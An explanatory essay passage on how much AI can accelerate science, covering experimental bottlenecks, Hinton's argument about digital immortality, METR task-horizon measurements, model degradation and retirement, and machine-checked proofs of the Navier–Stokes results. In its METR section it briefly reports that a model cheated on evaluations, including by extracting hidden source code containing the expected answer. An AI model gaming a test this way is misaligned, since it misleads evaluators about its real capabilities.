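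Some of these delays shrink if a laboratory spends more on them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) modelled a laboratory with a fixed budget that can move money from tasks machines have made cheap to tasks that still need people. Suppose machines do 80 per cent of the tasks and become 100 times more cost-effective. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/2, his formula gives progress about 13 times as fast, with an upper limit of 25 times. Amdahl's law, with the same share, gives 4.8 times, with a limit of 5. Jones's figures are higher because the laboratory spends its savings on more people for the slow tasks.

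A laboratory can spend money to fix a shortage of technicians or microscopes, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years will take that long even if the laboratory pays for more patients. Not ageing or dying wouldn't let an AI system shorten the trial either. But the system could begin a forty-year study of ageing and still be available to analyse the results after the human scientists who planned it had retired or died.

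### One drug from target to approval

The slow steps in developing the lung-cancer drug sotorasib were unusually short. Sotorasib blocks a mutant form of KRAS, a protein that researchers had linked to cancer in the early 1980s. For about thirty years, chemists found nowhere on the protein for a drug to attach. In 2013, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, tested many small molecules against the mutant protein and found a pocket that earlier images had not shown. Amgen gave sotorasib to its first patient in August 2018, and the FDA approved it less than three years later, in May 2021.

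About seven and a half years passed between the discovery of the pocket and the drug's approval. Designing molecules and testing them in cells and animals took nearly five of those years, and human trials and review took the rest. If AI had reduced the five years to one, the whole process would have taken a little under four years, about half as long. AI might also have saved some of the thirty years before 2013, but only if it could have predicted the pocket or chosen the right experiment to reveal it.

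The FDA approved the drug quickly because it shrank tumours in about a third of 124 patients. In a larger trial, it held the cancer back for a median of 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 months for ordinary chemotherapy. The FDA then declined to give full approval and asked for another trial, due by 2028, so doctors may still be finding out how much the drug helps fifteen years after the discovery of the pocket.

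Most drugs take longer to reach the market. Steven Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, gave these typical figures for the pharmaceutical industry:

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 | 51% |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works | 2.5 | 34% |
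| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Application, approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years in total. Faster thinking could shorten the first stage the most, because that is when chemists decide which molecules to make. But even if that stage took no time, development would still take nine years, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

AI has more room to improve the figures in the right-hand column. Only about one in nine drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Most failures per drug tested occur in Phase II, where about two in three fail, often because they don't work as hoped. If a better understanding of disease raised the Phase II success rate from 34 to 68 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, though each would take as long as before. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this gain because it describes only how long a project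 takes.

### Amodei's case for biology at ten times the speed

Amodei's forecast depends on this distinction. He expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, counting from when AI systems can do everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants. He sells AI systems, but he takes the slow steps seriously.

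He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries more than experiment time does. The same few people often make several such discoveries, and many took little money. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. New tools can also remove a slow step, for instance by letting biologists learn from cells in a dish what they once had to learn from live animals.

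Amodei's best-known example is weaker than it looks, because the discovery depended on experiments. He says that biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. But in 1987 they had seen only an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. They did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007, through experiments on bacteria used to make yoghurt, and they turned it into an editing tool in 2012. Better thinkers might have run those experiments sooner, but they would still have needed them. Researchers who make several great discoveries may also have better laboratories as well as more talent.

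Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because almost everything would have to work at the first attempt. Experiments have a minimum length, and researchers have to repeat some of them a minimum number of times. He thinks a drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would allow ten rounds of trial and error in a decade. If human trials take 6.5 years, as in the table, a decade allows only one round. His forecast for medicine therefore depends heavily on much shorter trials.

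Amodei expects faster clinical trials because he thinks most are slow due to drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But those trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus. A strong effect reduces the number of patients more reliably than it reduces the waiting time. A drug that prevents dementia twenty years later would still need a long trial, or some earlier sign that doctors could trust. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty for drugs against ageing.

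### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. On this view, even a very capable AI system changes medicine only as fast as hospitals and regulators learn to rely on it.

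Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when the hold-up is at the toll booth. Limited human attention is one cause of the hold-up in research. When more papers appear than anyone can read, researchers fall back on those that are already famous, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed.

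They also worry about errors, since using an AI tool takes less skill than spotting its mistakes. They had previously found flawed machine learning in more than 600 papers from 30 fields. They also fear that accurate predictions could keep bad theories in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements well by adding small circles to their orbits, and could have kept improving the fit without discovering that the Earth moves.

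Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the evidence that progress has slowed is disputable. They acknowledge that the disruption index, one of the measures they cite, does not count AlphaFold as disruptive. Their argument is mainly about people using AI to write more papers in the present system. Amodei describes AI systems that choose the experiments and perhaps read one another's work, so human attention might no longer limit them. The two forecasts conflict most directly over human trials and the adoption of new methods, where institutions set much of the pace.

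### What AI has sped up so far

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Charles Jones notes in his slides that ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. He attributes this to weak links, since reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Growing demand for scans could have had the same effect.

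Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Part of the difference in output may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The study covers decades of older methods as well as chatbots. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to AI drawing research towards subjects with plenty of existing data, which is what one would expect if gathering data is a slow step that AI does little to shorten.

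AI's share of a single discovery is harder to measure. Suppose biologists study an enzyme for four years and then give their findings to an AI system, which works out in a day what would have taken them another six months. If the system needed those findings, it shortened the project from four and a half years to four, a speed-up of about 1.1 times. If it could have reached the same answer from public data alone, it could have saved the biologists several years. In both cases, AI would have helped to make the discovery.

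### Fields with little to wait for

Bottlenecks do the least to stop AI from outpacing human researchers in fields where a computer can test an idea quickly and the test is enough to establish the result. These include theoretical computer science and the parts of programming that come before anyone has to use the product. Theoretical physics fits only partly, because a calculation can show that a theory is consistent but not that it is true. Computational chemistry fits to the extent that its simulations match real molecules. AI research also fits, except that its experiments need scarce computing power. Bottlenecks limit AI much more in medicine, ecology and the study of ageing.

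Mathematics is the field least protected by such steps. A proof needs no cells, patients, telescope or regulatory approval. If its steps are correct, the theorem is true, and a computer can check them when the proof is written in a suitable programming language. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model.

Mathematics does have one slow step, because other people have to read the proofs. If a mathematician spends 99 weeks finding a proof and a human colleague spends one week checking it, the check is a small part of the total. If the mathematician thought 100 times faster, finding the proof would take about a week, and the check would take up half the total. A drug company cannot skip testing on patients, because it needs to know whether they recover. Mathematicians could have a computer check the proof instead of a person, which would roughly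 double their speed again, but then nobody would have to understand the proof.

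## Whether AI systems really do not degrade or end (2022 onward)

In mathematics, where researchers have little to wait for, the pace of discovery depends mostly on how many AI systems are at work, how fast they think, and whether they keep their abilities through long tasks and over the years. Turing assumed that thinking machines would not die. In 2022 and 2023, Geoffrey Hinton explained what makes this possible in digital computers. But AI systems can make more mistakes as a task goes on, lose the ability to learn, or fall out of date, and companies usually retire them within a few years.

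### Hinton's two kinds of computation

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton compared two ways of building a machine that learns. The first uses ordinary digital computers, which keep software separate from hardware. Their chips are made so precisely, and run at such high power, that the same program gives the same results on any of them. A trained network's weights therefore work on any suitable computer and can outlast the one that produced them.

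The alternative is to let machines behave differently from one another. A low-power analog device, in which voltages and currents stand for numbers, could learn to use the quirks of its own components, as a brain does. It would need much less energy and less precise manufacturing. But weights that suit one device's quirks are useless in another, so when the device breaks, its knowledge is lost. Hinton called this mortal computation.

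A mortal device can still teach a younger one, which practises until its outputs match the older one's. Hinton and two colleagues explained in 2015 why this can work better than giving the student only the right answers. Given a photograph of a BMW, a trained network may assign a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the student learns something about what cars look like from the difference. People teach mostly through sentences, which convey less. Hinton (2023) calls education "a slow and painful process" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*

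Thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy gains from what the others studied. Hinton gave this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) records that he made the same case in a public lecture in Cambridge that May.

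"Thousands of times" is about right as a count of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for fifty years would read about 2.2 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, or 5,000 times as many. But people become good scientists after reading a tiny fraction of that, so a model seems to learn much less from each word.

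### Pooling during training and afterwards

The averaging happens at every step of training. Suppose three computers hold copies of a model in which one weight is 0.50, and each copy processes a different text. The first text would be easier to predict if the weight rose by 0.02, the second if it rose by 0.03, and the third if it fell by 0.02. The computers exchange these proposed changes, average them, and all set the weight to 0.51. They do this for every weight at once, so the copies end the step identical and each has learned from all three texts.

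This works because the copies match, so the five-millionth weight has the same function in each. The connections in two brains don't match in this way, and neither do the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights.

In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put printed English at roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a person saying a 100-letter sentence every five seconds, non-stop, would need about 1,600 years to pass on a trillion bits. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of what the computers exchange is redundant. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Yujun Lin and colleagues found that they could leave out 99.9 per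 cent of it without making the trained model worse. The person would need about a year and a half to pass on the rest.

Instances that are working for users do not pool anything in this way, because the company keeps their weights fixed, partly because of the cost of updating them. A conversation about an unsolved problem also contains no correct answer to check the model against, whereas in training the next word of the text shows whether the model's guess was right. A change that helps one user might make the model worse for another or reveal private information, and the company would have to test the model again after each change. Developers instead select some conversations and results and use them later to train a new version.

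Keeping the copies compatible seems to be a smaller obstacle. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of computers train separately for 500 steps between exchanges, and the resulting model was as good as one trained with constant exchange. For now, though, instances in use mostly share their discoveries in writing, as people do.

### How much comes from not dying

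Being able to move software from one machine to another has several benefits, and they differ enormously in size.

An instance that ran all the time would work 8,760 hours a year, 4.4 times as many as a person who works about 2,000. If it never needed a successor, it would gain a factor of about 1.7, based on the earlier estimate from the length of human training and careers. AI agents are also typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table assumes that they are five times faster and that a company runs a thousand copies.

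| Advantage over one person | Factor | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Working five times as fast | 5 | 2.3 |
| Working every hour of the year | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Never needing a successor | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Multiplying these factors gives about 37,000 times one person's effort. The total would still be about 22,000 if the systems needed successors, but only 37 if they could not be copied.

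These are measures of effort, and discoveries do not increase in proportion to effort. If λ in Jones's equation is 0.6, a thousand copies bring only about 63 times the benefit of one, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Copying is still by far the largest of the four.

Even 1.7 is probably too high, because copying provides most of the same benefit. A developer that scrapped its model every year would have to train only one replacement, which it could then copy a thousand times. A machine that lasted forever but could not be copied, such as one of Hinton's analog devices kept in perfect repair, would have only the three smaller advantages. A model's weights need to last only long enough to be copied, which could be as little as an afternoon.

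### Whether AI agents tire

A working chip's arithmetic does not become less accurate over thousands of hours of use, but AI agents fail more often at long tasks than at short ones. METR measures this by giving agents software tasks, most of which it has also paid skilled people to complete. It then fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the time people need for a task rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50%. It measures difficulty, and an agent may spend far less time on the task than a person would.

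Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of the fall. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/T),

where T is its 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and the agent could never recover from a mistake in any of them. Such an agent would not tire, since the last minute would be no riskier than the first.

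The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.322 times T, the 50% horizon. On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. For 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a 6% failure rate, while METR's curve gives 20%.

One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, 2^(−(t/T)^κ), which engineers use to describe how machines break down. If κ (kappa) is 1, the curve is Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the rate of failure falls during the task, and if it is above 1, the rate rises, as it would if the agent tired. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

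Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepts Hamilton's result and puts the models at about 0.6. The table shows what each value means for workers with the same 50% horizon.

| κ | A tenth of the horizon | At the horizon | Ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ord's half-life) | 93% succeed | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (AI models) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
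| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 20% |

On this reading, people hold up better on very long tasks, perhaps because they notice and correct their mistakes. Ord had seen signs of this in 2025. The people in METR's tests completed about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour ones. With a constant half-life of 90 minutes, they would have completed only 0.4 per cent of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 per cent, which is the figure for six hours.) He suggested that differences between the people might also explain the result.

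Claude Opus 4.5 still does not fit neatly. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a κ of about 0.48, closer to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models. This puzzled Ord, who thought there might be too little data on any single model to be sure.

### Easy tasks and steady workers

Hamilton's result may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, rather than from any change during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. In the first hour, 27 per cent of attempts fail. Of those that survive four hours, only about 7 per cent fail in the fifth, because nearly all attempts at the hard tasks have already failed. The failure rate seems to fall, although the agent never becomes more reliable on any task.

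METR's tasks do differ widely in this way. Among those that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task, however much data goes into it, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the single task that matches two one-hour attempts is shorter than two hours.

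Zhao applied this to METR's records of more than 60,000 attempts and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The results pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older data. They also did for most of the strongest models in the newer data, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. The analysis also depends on assumptions that the data cannot test, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao checked it. Even if the results are right, agents may not be tiring, because the difficulty of tasks for AI may grow faster than the time people need to do them.

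A better test makes the task longer without making any step harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The models made more mistakes per step as the task went on, and were more likely to make a mistake when earlier steps contained errors. Larger models had the same problem with past errors, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

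A model can also become less reliable simply because its context grows. The context is all the text the model can use at once, including its own earlier work. Kelly Hong and colleagues at the software company Chroma found this effect in the 18 models they tested for *Context Rot* (2025), even on simple tasks such as copying out a series of words. For *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, sometimes because it lost track of deliveries, but these failures had no clear connection with when the context filled up.

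This is the closest thing to tiredness in current systems, and it is quickly reversible because it comes from the accumulated text and leaves the weights unchanged. A new instance with an empty context works as well as the first did at the start, but it has no record of the work so far, whereas a tired mathematician can sleep and still remember the proof. Somebody has to give the new instance a summary, which may leave out a detail that later turns out to matter.

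By 2026, agents were doing better on long tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work that takes four to eight, between March and October. In Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a rate of 46 per cent on the shorter tasks implies about 21 per cent on the longer ones. The estimated rate was 35 per cent, which could mean that the agents recover from mistakes or that some long tasks are easy for them.

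### How far METR can still measure

METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than an agent's 50% horizon to estimate it. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

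The uncertainty is even greater at the high success rates that much useful work needs. METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's 99% horizon, the length of task a system can complete 99% of the time, is only a twentieth of METR's.

Cheating has also made the measurements less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

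In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models remained weaker at tasks that depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

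In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks like METR's overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's, compared with about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own correction for unclear or impossible requests. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers are new to each problem, whereas a researcher who knows the project may need a fraction of the time, so the same work counts as a shorter task. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, which real projects often lack.

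### Whether models age

Weights on a disk do not change from year to year, but training that continues for too long can damage a network's ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks to tell two categories of image apart, one pair of categories after another. In one experiment, a network got about 89 per cent of the images right on an early pair but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. The network had become worse at learning new pairs, which is different from forgetting old ones. Many of its units, the simple parts that make up a network, had stopped responding to any input.

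Dohare and colleagues prevented the damage by resetting a few of the least useful units during training, and these networks kept learning over thousands of tasks. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Clare Lyle and colleagues also had good results from combining two standard techniques, one that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range and one that stops its weights from growing too large.

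Most of these experiments used fairly small networks, but language models can have a similar problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Jacob Springer and colleagues, compared two versions of a small model, OLMo-1B. After the same further training, the version first trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the one first trained on 2.3 trillion. A developer with this problem can go back to an earlier saved copy, but that copy lacks whatever the model learned later.

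A series of models can also decline if each learns from the output of the last. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new set of texts, trained the next model on those, and so on. The ninth generation, given the start of a passage about church architecture, continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare things disappear first because any sample leaves some of them out, and the next model produces them even less often. That would be a serious fault in a scientific system, since unusual observations are sometimes the important ones.

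The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers do not replace all their old data. In their simple mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when each generation is trained only on the previous one's output, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size when new data are added to all the earlier data. Experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

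*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, is less reassuring because, in their analysis, even a small fixed share of poor generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Collapse is therefore avoidable as long as people keep the original data and can separate good generated data from bad. The rules of Go made that separation possible for AlphaGo Zero, but there are no such rules for checking a theory of ageing.

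A model's knowledge also goes out of date. A model trained on text up to a certain month has no record of later results and may go on recommending a drug that a later trial found harmful. Letting it search for recent papers helps, provided that it relies on them over its earlier training. Adding new facts to the weights is difficult. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), found that a model learned new facts more slowly than it learned from examples that matched its existing knowledge, and that as it learned the new facts it began to make more false statements about other things. Developers can still replace the model with a new one trained from the beginning on newer data.

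Hardware does wear out, but training can usually resume after a fault. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 per cent of them. That is only one interruption per chip in nearly six years, but so many chips have to work together that a single fault can stop them all. The system regularly saved the weights so that training could resume from the last copy, and it still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97 per cent for a three-month run on 9,600 chips.

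A chip that gives wrong answers without stopping is harder to deal with than one that stops, because its errors can also get into the saved copies of the weights. Meta recorded six such cases. Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), found that the individual errors were usually small but could gradually lead a model to different weights. If engineers notice the fault, they can return to a copy saved before it occurred.

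### Retirement

OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, though the model had not worn out and could presumably have answered questions just as well a year later. Companies retire models because each one takes up chips and staff time that they would rather use for its successor. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives this as the company's reason and acknowledges some of the drawbacks, including that researchers lose access to models they are still studying.

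A company can retire a model without deleting it, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and keeps a report with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company hopes to make past models available again one day, but has not promised to.

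When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve its models' weights, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the policy went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. That April, when GPT-4 left ChatGPT, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said on social media that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. His remark covered only GPT-4 and did not commit OpenAI to keeping its other models. Models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 3, are safer from a single company's decisions because many people hold copies.

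## Proofs checked by machine before anyone has understood them (2026)

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and other programs verified some of the proofs before anyone understood them. Mathematics has few of the slow steps that hold back medicine or ecology, so if machines can outpace people and leave them unable to follow, mathematicians should be among the first to notice.

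### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical paper leaves out many steps that its author trusts trained readers to fill in, but a proof written in the programming language Lean has to include them all. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, and mathematicians soon began using it too, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

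To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first defines a number n as even if some whole number k satisfies n = k + k. The two even numbers can then be written as a + a and b + b. The author chooses a + b as the k for their sum, and must show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b). This follows because neither the order nor the grouping of numbers in a sum changes the total. Both facts are in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

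Whenever a proof uses a fact, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the fact fits the expressions it is applied to and gives exactly the result claimed. The facts in Mathlib rest on earlier facts, and ultimately on three axioms that Lean accepts without proof. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean then lists it among the theorem's assumptions.

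Lean's kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. Even if a language model produces a thousand plausible but faulty arguments, the kernel should reject them all. Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written other kernels in different languages. Two independent programs are unlikely to contain the same bug.

But a valid proof may still prove the wrong thing. Suppose a programmer defining prime numbers forgets an exception and writes "a whole number above 1 that no whole number divides". Every number divides itself, so nothing is prime under this definition. Lean would accept a proof that every prime is greater than a million, because with no primes there can be no counterexample. Someone who knows what a prime is has to read the definition to catch the mistake.

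Open research problems are harder to state than the definition of a prime. In February 2026, members of the Lean community (2026) discussed a research text that said an expert must still judge whether a verified proof addresses the intended question. Authors might also cheat. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), one member recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, others immediately thought of ways to fool it.

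### Navier–Stokes, with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with the speed at some point becoming infinite. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each one.

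Proving any one of four statements would solve the official problem. In statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats like wallpaper (B). In C and D, some flow breaks down in those settings, and a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof of both C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The fluid in the proof starts at rest, so the force has to set it moving. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

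According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, the company launched its agents on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and the agents reached the result about 88 hours later. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 2,000 years to read. OpenAI said the agents ran on an unreleased model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra wrote and verified the Lean version in another 17 hours.

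In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated how long that second step would once have taken. He supposed that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook, which put the 166-page paper at 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. The multiple of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours are elapsed time, regardless of how many copies of the model were running. Even with large errors in the estimate, the gap between the two times would be enormous.

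The agents had human work to build on. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the result a milestone, but noted that its strategy is closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Quanta Magazine reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also been working on related equations, and announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI did. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method, which OpenAI denied. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

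### A paper that differs from its code

OpenAI described its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), posted online on 6 October. They found that the code often makes stronger assumptions than the corresponding passages of OpenAI's paper.

Their main example is Lemma 8.6, which uses limits on one quantity (the input) to limit how sharply another (the output) can vary. Mathematicians measure this variation with derivatives, or rates of change. To control the same number of derivatives of the output, the code needs limits on one more derivative of the input than the paper does. Lean has therefore checked an easier claim than the one in print, because the code's version assumes more.

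The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the solution. Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But people who want to know why the result holds will read the paper, and Lean has not checked all of its argument. If they get stuck at Lemma 8.6, the mistake may be in the paper.

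The paper is hard to read. Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy it resembles, called it "a bit of a Frankenstein" of different parts of research, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. If a leading expert on the problem finds the argument unclear, other mathematicians will probably need a lot of help to follow it.

### Hundreds of problems in one release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues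 consider normal for research at this level.

The 9 per cent success rate was on problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. The 372 included 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

The ability to last indefinitely contributed little to this. A system that lasted three hours could have solved a typical problem on the list, and one that lasted four days could have solved Navier–Stokes. Long-lived systems might matter more for problems that take years of accumulated work.

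Some of the October proofs depend on one another, which makes them harder to check. One 62-page paper is about whether a computer program could tell, for every equation like y² = x³ − 2, if it has a solution in fractions. The paper's answer depends on two new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. Anyone checking the paper has to check those results too, or wait for someone else to do it. OpenAI provided the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its proofs, so readers usually cannot see which approaches failed.

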